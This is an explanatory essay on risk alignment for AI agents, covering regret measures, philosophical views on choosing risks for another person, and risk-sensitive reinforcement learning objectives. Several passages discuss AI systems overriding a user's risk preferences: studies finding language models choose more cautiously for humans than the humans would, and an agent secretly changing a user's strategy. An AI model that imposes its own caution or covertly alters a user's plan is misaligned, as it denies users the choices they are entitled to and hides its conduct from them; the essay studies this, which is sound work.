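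This measure uses the units of the return. A regret in utility would depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, and could not cover users like Bob, who don't maximise expected utility. For a class of environments, we can take the largest regret across them. For example, if the agent has Bob's attitude, the agent's regret for Alice is 0 in the running example. It is 1 in the environment with the sure 8, where Alice considers the gamble equivalent to a sure 9. The agent's regret over the two environments is therefore 1. The risk-neutral manager's regret is 0 in the trial and 1 million dollars with the full portfolio.

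Certainty equivalents require a quantity, such as money, in which the user can name a sure amount they consider as good as a given lottery. The user must also know the odds, or at least have an opinion about them. If the user dislikes not knowing the odds, an attitude decision theorists call ambiguity aversion, describing their preferences takes more information than a lottery contains.

### Testing the definition on cases

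The table gives the regret of both policies in the running example for three users.

| Policy | Risk-neutral user | Utility √x (Alice) | Utility x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Risky | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The user in the last column is risk-seeking and finds the gamble as good as a sure 7.78. She might need 10 units by tonight and have little use for less. An agent that takes the safe 5 for her does worse, by her own standard, than one that gambles for Alice. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) also applies the term "risk alignment" to users of this kind. It fits language models to described personas, including some who seek risk in both gains and losses. For those personas, training lowered the estimated loss-aversion parameter of OLMo, an open language model, from 1.03 to 0.98, a small change in the right direction.

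An agent that maximises expected return ranks every sure outcome as Alice does, but it gambles when she would rather take the safe 5. Agreeing on sure outcomes doesn't limit her regret, which grows to 2,250 if we multiply all the returns by 1,000. Her preference also depends on how much she already has. Once she has 20 units, she prefers the gamble, and an agent that still takes the safe 5 has a regret of about 0.2.

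Choice alignment is trivial in an environment without chance. Lazzati and Metelli prove in their Proposition 3.2 that if every action has only one possible result, the policies that maximise the expectation of U(G) are the same as those that maximise G, for any increasing U. With a fixed starting state, a policy that doesn't randomise leads to a single return, and an increasing function preserves the order of these returns. The agent that maximises expected return therefore makes the right choice for every user in the table. A gridworld in which every move succeeds can't be used to test whether such an agent is risk-aligned. The test needs some chance, for instance squares on which the agent may slip.

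The proposition concerns optimal policies, so ranking alignment can still fail in an environment without chance. Suppose three roads return 0, 5 and 11. A policy that chooses between the roads returning 0 and 11 by coin toss produces the earlier gamble. A risk-neutral agent ranks this policy above the road that returns 5, while Alice ranks it below. The road that returns 11 is better than both, so the disagreement doesn't affect what the agent does.

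U must apply to the total return rather than to each step's reward. An agent that took the square root of each step's reward would prefer two rewards of 4 to a reward of 9 followed by a reward of 0. It would get a return of 8 instead of 9, which is a mistake about the task unrelated to risk.

The agent and the user sometimes face different lotteries. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an agent that maximises its principal's reward but has limited liability, meaning that it does not bear losses beyond the end of the interaction. In the paper's example, an assistant's user may walk away after a very disruptive answer. The process then ends for the assistant, but the user still has to deal with the disruption. In the running example, suppose the bad result of the risky policy later causes the user a loss of 20. She faces 11 or −20, which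 averages −4.5, but the agent still counts 11 or 0. Even if both are risk-neutral, the agent gambles and she has a regret of 9.5. A heavier penalty on the bad result would not help, because the agent does not count that loss. L_π must therefore include all the user's outcomes, including those after the run.

### Risk aversion is a property of the agent alone

Risk alignment is a relation between an agent and a particular user, so an agent can be risk-aligned with one person but not another. Risk aversion, by contrast, can be established without knowing whom the agent works for. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on tasks such as steering a drone through uncertain wind and allocating funds in an uncertain market, and found that some had stable risk attitudes across tasks. A stable attitude makes a model more predictable, but we have to compare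 it with a user's attitude to know whether the model is risk-aligned with that user.

Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for a human by estimating that person's preferences, and five chose more cautiously than they did for themselves. For gambles averaging 10 tokens, the certainty equivalent of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 9.60 to 7.76. Suppose the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and Alice finds it as good as a sure 5. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 7.76 would not be cautious enough for her, because it would gamble even when offered a sure 6, leaving her the equivalent of 1 token worse off. The same agent would be too cautious for a risk-neutral user, because it would accept a sure 9 instead of a gamble that the user values at 10.

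### A safety constraint permits or forbids

A constraint sets a limit, such as "the chance of ending with nothing must not exceed 10 percent", but doesn't determine how to choose among the options that satisfy it. In the running example, an agent that maximises expected return under this limit takes the risky action with probability 0.2, which brings the chance of ending with nothing to exactly 10 percent and gives an expected return of 5.1. Alice finds the resulting lottery only as good as a sure 4.50, so the agent has a regret of about 0.50 even though it obeys the constraint.

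The same limit can rule out gambles the user wants. An 89 percent chance of 1,000 violates it, although Alice finds that gamble as good as getting 792 for certain. Lazzati and Metelli compare their approach to inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator's reward is known and infers a separate cost that describes the constraints. They instead infer a utility function, which allows a large enough gain to make up for a risk.

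Some language models seem to treat serious consequences as constraints. In scenarios where a low outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, Mikaelson and colleagues found that rewording the prompt hardly changed the models' certainty equivalents. They tentatively suggest that some models adopt a single rule of never crossing the threshold. This rule suits a user who would refuse every gamble that might close the bridge, but not one who would accept a tiny chance of closure for a large enough benefit.

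### Chance in the environment and uncertainty about the reward

An agent may also be cautious because it doesn't know what the user wants. This caution concerns the agent's knowledge of the reward, whereas a user's attitude towards risk concerns what may happen in the world. The forum post *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* uses "risk-averse" in the first sense and computes the policy from a probability distribution over possible true reward functions. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines a risk-sensitive policy with uncertainty that arises because people of different backgrounds give different answers. A later section describes such algorithms.

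The two kinds of caution can call for different actions. Suppose Alice's robot can either set out with her parcels, which will earn her 11 or nothing depending on traffic, or bring her a crate that is certain to arrive. Alice knows what the crate is worth to her, but the robot's data are equally consistent with a value of 11 and a value of 0.

| Action | If Alice values the crate | If she does not |
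|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 11 or 0, with equal chance | 11 or 0, with equal chance |
| Crate | 11 for certain | 0 for certain |

From the robot's point of view, each action has a 50 percent chance of 11. A robot that shares Alice's aversion to chance and averages over what it doesn't know about her values the parcels at 2.75 and the crate at 5.5, so it brings the crate. A robot that is risk-neutral about traffic but prepares for the worst possible reward function values the parcels at 5.5 and the crate at 0, so it sets out with the parcels. If the robot treats both uncertainties as the same gamble between 11 and 0, it values the two actions equally.

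Alice could resolve the robot's doubt about the crate by answering one question, but no answer would remove the risk from traffic. When the robot has to act without asking, she loses 2.75 (the value of the parcels to her) if it brings a crate she doesn't want and 8.25 if it leaves behind one she does. Her attitude towards chance determines the size of these losses, but not how a robot that is unsure of her wishes should weigh them against each other.

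The boundary is less sharp for Alice's decision to use the robot. Before she delegates, she may not know which errand it will choose, and the possibility that it will misjudge her is then part of the lottery she faces. Her attitude towards risk could reasonably apply to that lottery too. We therefore have to say, when we state a regret, whether we are judging the robot's action, given what Alice actually wants, or her decision to rely on it.

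## Whether the agent should share the user's attitude towards risk

The argument for risk alignment is that an aligned agent acts on its user's preferences, and the user's attitude towards risk is one of them, so the agent should take the risks that the user would take. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz rely on this argument. Both premises are open to doubt. An agent might serve its user well without following every preference she has, and her attitude towards risk may be only a way of pursuing what she wants, not part of what she wants.

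Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), isolates the question with a choice between two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. The patient values every year equally, and she and her doctor agree about the odds. A patient who is risk-neutral in years would take the gamble, but a cautious one might accept an average loss 0.2 years larger to avoid the risk of losing 18. If the doctor has to decide for the cautious patient, must he choose as she would?

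The question presupposes that both patients are rational. Thoma assumes, as a growing number of decision theorists do, that rational people may differ in how much risk they accept. If rationality instead required everyone to be risk-neutral in what they value, the cautious patient would be making a mistake, and the doctor might overrule her caution as he would correct a miscalculation.

An agent can accommodate much ordinary caution by maximising the user's expected utility. In the running example, Alice prefers the safe 5 because each further unit matters less to her, so such an agent will take it. Bob also prefers the 5, but he values every unit equally. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma calls caution like Bob's "pure" risk aversion. The dispute is about whether an agent that accepts how Bob values outcomes must also accept his attitude towards risk.

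### Three views of choosing for another person

Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude towards risk someone should use when choosing for another person. On the permissive view, the chooser may use any rational attitude, including their own. On the required view, the chooser must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, regardless of either person's own attitude. On the deferential view, the chooser must use the other person's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out. Risk alignment is the deferential view applied to artificial agents.

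Intuitions conflict. Buchak thinks that when we know another person's attitude towards risk, we take ourselves to be bound by it in choosing for them. Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. People's behaviour doesn't consistently match either view. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found that people's predictions of what someone would choose bear little relation to what they choose for that person. They choose more cautiously for others than for themselves in some settings, and less cautiously in different ones. Thoma observes that only the permissive view implies that people don't regularly fail in their obligations, but they may well do so.

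Thoma reports two main arguments for deference. The first is that a person's attitude towards risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest. A treatment with a certain loss of two years is then better for the cautious patient than the gamble, but not for the risk-neutral one. The second is based on autonomy, since overruling a competent person's caution for her own good looks paternalistic. According to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, Nicholas Makins similarly argues that doctors should consider patients' attitudes towards risk as well as their preferences about outcomes.

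Bovens defends the permissive view by appealing to the chooser's sense of responsibility. A decision-maker may legitimately say that he can't let something terrible happen on his watch. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude really belongs to the decision-maker, it is unclear why he may be more cautious than the patient but not bolder. Bovens's argument also applies poorly to machines, because an agent that feels no responsibility has no such reason to choose its own attitude. Its developer might have such a reason, though, since a developer can be answerable for what the agent does.

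### Whether people value their attitude for itself

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, uses an example to distinguish two ideas of what a risk attitude is. A cautious client discovers that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. She could have lost everything, but the bet paid off, and she now has slightly more money than a safer investment would have earned. The question is whether she has been deprived of anything she values.

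If her caution is instrumental, a strategy for getting money, the answer seems to be no. Although she would have gone about it differently, she has the money. If she values safety for its own sake, the answer is yes, because she did not want anyone to take such risks with her savings, however they turned out. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats this as a narrower question than whether the adviser wronged her, which could also depend on whether she gave informed consent.

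Buchak takes the instrumental view. In her theory, utilities record everything a person ultimately wants, and the risk function records how the person pursues it. Other decision theorists, including Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, hold that people can desire chances just as they desire outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two travellers who equally dislike waiting at airports and missing flights. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. They could differ in strategy, but Pat also seems more content to wait because waiting is less risky, in which case her peace of mind would be part of what she gets from arriving early.

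Thoma argues that the case for deferring to a person's risk attitude depends heavily on whether the attitude is a value or a strategy. If people value features of gambles for their own sake, then any reason to respect their other values also applies to their risk attitudes. If a risk attitude is only a strategy, an adviser who uses a different reasonable strategy may still be pursuing the client's good, so the client's interests would no longer be a reason to defer. The argument from autonomy would then depend on whether the attitude is a morally important feature of the person. Thoma compares such an attitude to the habit of always taking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, which someone shopping for that person doesn't have to follow.

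The comparison probably makes risk attitudes look more trivial than they are. The two lettuces are equally good, so the shopper would pay nothing to get the left one. Bob considers the gamble in the running example worth 2.75, so he would give up as much as 2.25 of his sure 5 to avoid it. A preference this strong is hard to treat as an arbitrary habit, although a defender of the instrumental view can answer that people also pay for things they value only as means. A risk attitude could also resemble a resolution, as Buchak and Dylan Murray have argued. Thoma doubts that this would bind anyone else, because people's reasons to keep their own resolutions may not apply to those who act for them.

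The adviser may be at fault even on the instrumental view. That view allows him to pursue the client's ends with any reasonable attitude towards risk, but a bet that risks all of someone's savings for a slight gain may not be reasonable for anyone.

Thoma also mentions that a cautious person might want someone who acts for her to be more daring. An agent that learned from demonstrations of her own behaviour would then copy the wrong attitude to risk. It would do better to ask her which risks she wants it to take.

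### Proxies and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* proposes that the right attitude towards risk depends on the agent's role. A proxy, such as an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, represents its user and should act as the user would. Press representatives and executors of estates play the same role among humans. A proxy that took much greater or smaller risks than its user would misrepresent that person. A tool only has to produce good results. Doctors and travel agents serve their clients in this way, and people don't usually take their choices to reflect what the client is like.

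Deference suits a proxy. For tools, Clatterbuck and colleagues think that developers may set the attitude, or narrowly limit it, provided that users can make an informed choice between products. Their model is the menu of funds that an investment firm offers, such as these portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
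|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Final value of 10,000 dollars | 389,519 | 676,126 | 892,028 |
| Average yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

The menu of portfolios lets a cautious investor avoid large losses without anyone measuring her attitude towards risk, but experts have already restricted her choice by leaving out any portfolio that consists entirely of stocks.

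Clatterbuck and colleagues list five designs that fall between a proxy that copies its user completely and a tool with one risk attitude for everyone. A developer could copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or use the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. It could also offer a menu of agents, or set an attitude that varies with the domain and the stakes, so that an agent handling savings is more cautious than one booking restaurants.

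Preference-based reinforcement learning can serve either model. A user who supplies the comparisons herself gives the agent some of the information a proxy needs. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors made the comparisons based on a short description of the task, so the learned reward could not reflect any particular user's attitude towards risk.

### When the agent does not know the user's attitude

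Every agent starts out not knowing its user's attitude towards risk, and many will never learn it. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) considers how we should choose for someone whose attitude we don't know. Suppose that an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. A reasonable person could choose either for himself, but Buchak argues that you should choose ice for your acquaintance, because you can't subject him to a risk he might not take. If a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely, heat becomes the right choice.

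She generalises this into what she calls the Risk Principle: when choosing for someone, we should use their attitude towards risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. "Within reason" excludes attitudes that are coherent but excessive, such as that of a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident.

Buchak's example of a risky start-up shows how much the assumption can matter. A worker's present job has a utility of 4. The start-up offers a 20 percent chance of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7, so its expected utility is 4.01. A person with the risk function p², like Bob, values it at about 3.10, while one with the risk function √p values it at about 4.88. If p² is the most cautious reasonable function, someone who must choose for a stranger should keep the stranger in the present job.

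Buchak contrasts choosing whether to take a gamble for an acquaintance with buying him ice cream. If you don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, neither is the default, and learning that most people prefer chocolate gives you a reason to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would take a gamble is not enough reason to take it for him if a sizable minority would refuse. This is a reason not to give an agent the typical risk attitude of its user's demographic group.

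She justifies the asymmetry by considering what we could say to the person afterwards. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, we owe the person an explanation, and we owe a stronger one if they end up badly off. To someone in intense pain, "It might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. But a person who misses a large benefit also deserves an explanation, so we should not consider only the worst case. If we know that the person wanted the risk, that justifies taking it, however things turn out.

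In the running example, an agent that maximises expected return gambles by default, whereas an agent following Buchak's principle would take the sure 5 until it had evidence that the user wanted the gamble.

This cautious default does not minimise the largest possible regret. Suppose the user is either Bob or Carol, who like Bob values each unit equally but has the risk function √p. The gamble is worth 2.75 to Bob and 7.78 to Carol. Gambling for Bob leaves him 2.25 worse off by his own valuation, while taking the safe 5 for Carol leaves her 2.78 worse off by hers, so an agent minimising its largest possible regret would gamble. Buchak's principle still favours the 5, because a user left with nothing has a stronger complaint than one who has 5 and wanted a chance at 11. Whether this is right depends on her claim that worse results need more justification, which she supports by example. Thoma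 thinks the asymmetry is not explained well enough.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even when it does not maximise expected utility. She thinks this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. On Thoma's account of the argument, a gamble may offer the person's only chance of a minimally decent life. If a user needs 10 units by tonight to keep her home, a cautious agent that takes the 5 instead of gambling for 10 leaves her no chance of keeping it. But Thoma also cites Jonker, who argues instead that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know their attitudes to risk.

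Buchak has also defended the cautious default by comparing a person's possible future selves to different people and arguing that we should give priority to the worst off. Thoma objects that this argument would imply that we should be cautious even when we know the person prefers to take the risk. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) again linked choosing for one person to distributing benefits among many, and offered a schema meant to cover both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

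### Reckless users and other people

Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable to build a car that drove 30 miles an hour above the speed limit and cut across lanes of traffic because its user drives that way. They find it debatable whether such a car would even be aligned with the user, since it would match her stated preferences but probably not her deeper wish to avoid injury.

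However, most of what is wrong with the car has nothing to do with the user's interests. Her interests and autonomy can support deference about risks she bears herself, but they give her no authority to decide what risks pedestrians should bear. Deference therefore needs a limit, which is compatible with the simple argument if we restrict that argument to risks to the user.

The limit raises the question of whose attitude the agent should adopt when it puts others at risk. In the experiment by Tung, Wu and colleagues, a robot moves among pedestrians. If its owner compares clips of its behaviour, her answers may reveal how she feels about a small chance of a collision, but not how the pedestrians feel. Since the robot can't know their attitudes, Buchak's principle would require it to assume the most cautious reasonable one. For public risks, Thoma cites Scharding's proposal to use the population's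 average attitude instead.

When an agent acts for several people whose attitudes towards risk are known, deferring to all of them can produce strange results. Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans for Bob and Carol, and a coin toss determines what each of them gets.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Bob 8, Carol 8 | Bob 4, Carol 4 |
| Unequal | Bob 5.5, Carol 10 | Bob 5.5, Carol 2 |

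Bob values the equal plan at 5 and the unequal plan at 5.5, and Carol values them at about 6.83 and 7.66, so both prefer the unequal plan. They do so even though the equal plan is certain to give them more in total and divide it evenly. An agent that treated both as risk-neutral would choose the equal plan, because it averages 6 for each of them, which is better for Bob and no worse for Carol.

Thoma reports general results about conflicts of this kind. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat conclude from one of them that we should at least sometimes use a single attitude to risk when choosing for others, either risk-neutral or risk-averse. They accept that a duty to defer to people's known attitudes might override this conclusion. In the example, an agent could reasonably choose the unequal plan if Bob and Carol both asked for it. Mogensen objects to the claim that respect for others' attitudes requires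 us to avoid risks when we choose for future generations, who cannot be asked.

Users can also be reckless when only their own interests are at stake. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the adviser doesn't have to help. An agent could likewise decline a task instead of carrying it out more cautiously than the user wants. Refusing leaves the user free to act for himself, unlike secretly changing the strategy.

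### Short-term caution and long-term aims

A person's attitudes towards risk can also conflict. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a client who prefers safe deposits to stocks in the short term but is also averse to the risk of retiring with too little money. If she always chooses the safe investment, she will very probably retire with much less than she could have had. Over the years covered by the Schwab figures, the conservative portfolio grew to less than half the value of the aggressive one. An adviser who wants to defer to her has to decide which of her attitudes to follow.

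If she cares only about the sum at retirement, and neither minds losses along the way nor needs the money early, the agent should apply her attitude towards risk to that sum and ignore the losses. But the aggressive portfolio lost as much as 44.4 percent at one point, and a client who panicked and sold would not have received its final value. The Schwab figures also cover a single stretch of history, so they don't show how likely the aggressive portfolio was to do worse.

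The conflict is therefore a poor reason to stop deferring to the user, but it does mean that the period over which the agent asks about risk matters. An agent cannot learn how someone would trade a bad year against a comfortable retirement by asking about clips that last one or two seconds, like those Christiano and colleagues showed people.

### Many copies of the same agent

Thoma raises a harder problem for deference that arises when many copies of an agent face similar choices. A rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, yet Thoma expects that many people would save the one for certain, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in doing so. Even if the chance of saving three were only 34 percent, a risk-neutral centre would have to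 make the second choice, because it would save 1.02 people on average.

Suppose a designer has to set one rule for a hundred independent choices of this kind. Always taking the sure option saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 people below 0.5 percent. Always taking the sure option therefore looks unreasonable, even though caution was reasonable for a single choice.

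Her self-driving car example has the same structure. The car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such choices, always staying would kill 300 people on average, and always changing lanes would kill 200. If the choices are independent, the chance that always changing lanes kills more people than always staying is about 1 in 10,000.

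The "moral proxy problem" is Thoma's name for the question of whom the agent acts for. An agent that acts for an individual user should sometimes be risk-averse, but one that acts for a designer or regulator, who controls many such choices at once, should be risk-neutral in each. She doesn't think we can avoid the conflict by saying the agent acts for everyone, because its design has to follow one perspective or the other.

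How widely this argument applies depends on who receives the total. If a hundred copies of an agent all work for Bob, he has good reason to consider their combined results. The total from a hundred independent plays of the running gamble averages 550, with a typical deviation of about 55. Bob values the hundred plays together at about 519, so he prefers them to a sure 500, although he would decline any single play. An agent that gambles a hundred times for him is deferring to his attitude towards risk, applied to the total.

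If the copies work for a hundred different people like Bob, no one person receives the total winnings. About half will end up with nothing, and the others' winnings do not compensate them. They could agree beforehand to share the winnings equally, which would make the gamble attractive to everyone, but without such an agreement each has the same reason to decline as before. Deaths are different because a regulator is responsible for the total number.

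As Thoma says, the argument also assumes that the gambles are independent. If a hundred copies all buy the same volatile share, they win or lose together, so their combined purchases are as risky as a single gamble with larger stakes.

### An attitude fixed by the developer

These cases give developers some reason to set an agent's attitude themselves. A fixed attitude can rule out recklessness towards third parties and avoid conflicts between users. It can also give the agent a track record that users can consult before relying on it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* adds that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, so a reckless agent exposes them to legal claims and damages their reputation.

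The usual training objective already makes the agent risk neutral, so developers disagree less about whether to fix an attitude towards risk than the debate might suggest. Thoma interprets this as an unspoken decision to treat the agent as acting for its designer. A developer who gave every user a cautious agent would be replacing risk neutrality with another fixed attitude.

The reasons for giving the agent a fixed attitude towards risk support different attitudes. Concern for the total results of many independent choices supports risk neutrality. On Buchak's principle, an agent that doesn't know the user's attitude should be cautious, but only until it learns more. Bovens's concern about bad outcomes on one's watch would also favour caution, though more for the developer's sake than the user's.

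One argument against any fixed attitude towards risk is that governments and companies should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Thoma considers this a promising argument for letting users adjust the settings. She notes that companies would otherwise gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and that users would have to live with choices they would not have made. A default that users can change, within limits that protect others, avoids the worst of both problems, but only if someone can find out what attitude a user has.

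### Whether a user has one attitude to share

Economists often measure risk attitudes with a price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. It contains ten choices between a fairly safe option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each option has a 10 percent chance of paying its higher prize. The chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row until the higher prize is certain. The table shows six of the rows and the choices implied by expected value and by the formulas for Alice and Bob.

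| Chance of higher prize | Average of A | Average of B | Risk-neutral choice | Alice's choice | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 | 0.48 | A | A | A |
| 40% | 1.76 | 1.60 | A | A | A |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.98 | B | A | A |
| 60% | 1.84 | 2.35 | B | A | A |
| 70% | 1.88 | 2.73 | B | B | B |
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.85 | B | B | B |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, a risk-neutral person chooses the safer option, A, four times and then switches to the riskier option, B. Someone who switches later is risk-averse, and someone who switches earlier is risk-seeking. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reports that, depending on the condition, 56 to 81 percent of subjects were risk-averse, 13 to 29 percent risk-neutral, and 6 to 15 percent risk-seeking. In a 1980 study, Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers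 were somewhat risk-averse, and more so when the stakes were higher.

So most users probably aren't risk-neutral, but the price list doesn't show exactly what their attitude to risk is. Alice and Bob both choose A six times. An agent that knew only these answers could not tell which of them it was serving, so it would not know what to do when they disagree, as they do about the even chance of 16 or 4. The list also doesn't show whether a user's caution comes from how she values outcomes or from how she treats risk, and much of the argument about deference depends on that distinction.

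Alice's answers also depend on whether she counts what she already owns. If she counted 20 dollars of savings, she would switch after four choices, as a risk-neutral person would.

Real people vary in more ways than this. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* finds that detailed measurements of risk attitudes contain many inconsistencies across individuals, contexts and methods of elicitation. It also concludes that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. When Holt and Laury multiplied their payoffs by 20, 50 and 90, their subjects' answers hardly changed if the larger sums were hypothetical, but the subjects became much more cautious if the sums were real. An agent that learned from hypothetical questions about large sums could therefore take risks that its user would refuse with her own money.

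Such inconsistencies may arise because the user has one stable attitude and the methods measure it with error, in which case more questions will help. If her attitude differs between money and health, or between small and large stakes, the agent has to ask about the kind of choice it will make for her. If the way we ask a question partly determines her answer, there may be no settled attitude for the agent to copy. Buchak leaves open whether her principle requires us to know a person's attitude in general, in the relevant domain or in the particular choice. If we must know it in the particular choice, an agent would rarely know enough to depart from caution without asking the user about that choice.

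A language model that acts for someone may have only a description of that person to go on. There is limited evidence that models can reproduce a described attitude towards risk. Training on risk-seeking personas barely changed OLMo's estimated loss aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues found that some models were more cautious when choosing for a human. That caution may be a sensible default for an unknown person, but it doesn't show that the models could match a known one. A stricter test would be to describe Alice and Bob to a model and check whether it chooses differently for them where their preferences differ.

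## How the objectives of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning compare

An agent that acts on a user's attitude towards risk needs an objective other than maximising its average return. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning have developed such objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the field to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who also named it. The field's objectives differ in whose attitude they can represent and in how hard they are to optimise.

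### The main objectives

The most direct choice is the expected utility of the return, E[U(G)], where G is the return of a run and U is an increasing function. If U(G) = √G, the agent ranks policies as Alice does. The certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(G)]), gives the same ranking and has the same units as the return.

Howard and Matheson used an exponential utility. Its certainty equivalent is

−(1/a) ln E[exp(−aG)],

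where a sets the strength of the aversion. For small a, this is approximately E[G] − (a/2) Var(G), so a works like a price on variance, and a negative a makes the agent seek risk. In the running example, where the agent chooses between a safe return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, the gamble is worth about 4.06 when a = 0.1, and the agent takes the 5. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call this objective, also known as entropic risk, the most widely used one in the field, mainly because it is mathematically tractable. They note that "risk-sensitive" often serves as a synonym for it.

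Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of cases, has a second form that is easier to optimise, which Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

Here b is a target, and the agent's score is b minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below b. For the risky policy and α = 0.75, a target of 5 gives a score of 1.67, a target of 11 gives 3.67, and a target of 12 gives 3.33. The best target is 11, and its score of 3.67 is the CVaR we found earlier for this α.

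CVaR is also the lowest expected return an adversary could cause by multiplying each outcome's probability by up to 1/α. With α = 0.75, the adversary can raise the chance of getting nothing from 1/2 to 2/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance of getting 11 and an expected return of 3.67.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat several objectives as cases of one formula, the optimised certainty equivalent:

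max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret b as the amount that the decision-maker consumes today, before knowing what their income will be. Setting u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR, and u(t) = (1 − exp(−at))/a gives the exponential objective. A quadratic u gives the mean minus half the variance, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz restrict this case to returns that never exceed their average by more than 1. Outside that range, the formula can give absurd values, such as −9.6 for the risky policy, which never returns less than 0.

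Under every objective in this family, a lottery's value is at most its expected return, so none of them can represent a user who seeks risk. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value by exactly that amount, so what a user already owns never changes her choice. The family therefore can't represent Alice, who declines the gamble when she has nothing but takes it when she has 20 units.

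All these objectives are static, meaning that they apply a risk measure ρ once, to the whole return. A nested objective applies it again at every step:

- Static: ρ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)
- Nested: ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …)))

We compute a nested value by working backward from the last step. At each step, we replace each uncertain continuation with its risk-adjusted value, then treat that value as certain when we move one step back.

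### Why the best action may depend on past rewards

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the main difficulty of static objectives with a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble after earning 1,000 euros on the way to this choice, and to take the sure 50 after earning nothing.

Suppose the gamble offers even chances and the person has Alice's utility function. If she has nothing, the sure 50 euros has a utility of √50, about 7.07, while the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. If she already has 1,000 euros, the sure 50 gives 32.40 and the gamble 32.77. She therefore takes the sure 50 in the first case and the gamble in the second, as Lazzati and Metelli describe.

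A policy that depends only on the current state must treat the two situations alike. If the person is equally likely to arrive with 0 or with 1,000 euros, always taking the 50 is worth as much to her as a sure 390 euros, and always gambling is worth 378. A policy that also depends on her past earnings is worth 397. An agent that maximises the average return doesn't need to track past earnings, because they add the same amount to every option. Some policy based on the current state alone is therefore always optimal for it.

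### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

The mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder published a remedy in 2014 that turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Lazzati and Metelli describe a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

1. Replace each state s by a pair (s, y), where y is the reward earned so far. At the start, y is 0.
2. Let s change as before, and add each new reward to y.
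3. Pay the agent nothing until the last step, then pay it U(y), where y now includes the final reward.
4. Use any standard method to find the policy with the highest expected payment.

The new process gives a single reward per run, equal to U(G), so its expected return is E[U(G)], the quantity we wanted to maximise. In the euro example, the single state in which the person chooses becomes two states, (s, 0) and (s, 1,000), and the policy can assign a different action to each. Bäuerle and Rieder proved that the resulting policy is optimal even among those that use the entire history, so the agent needs to remember only the running total from the past.

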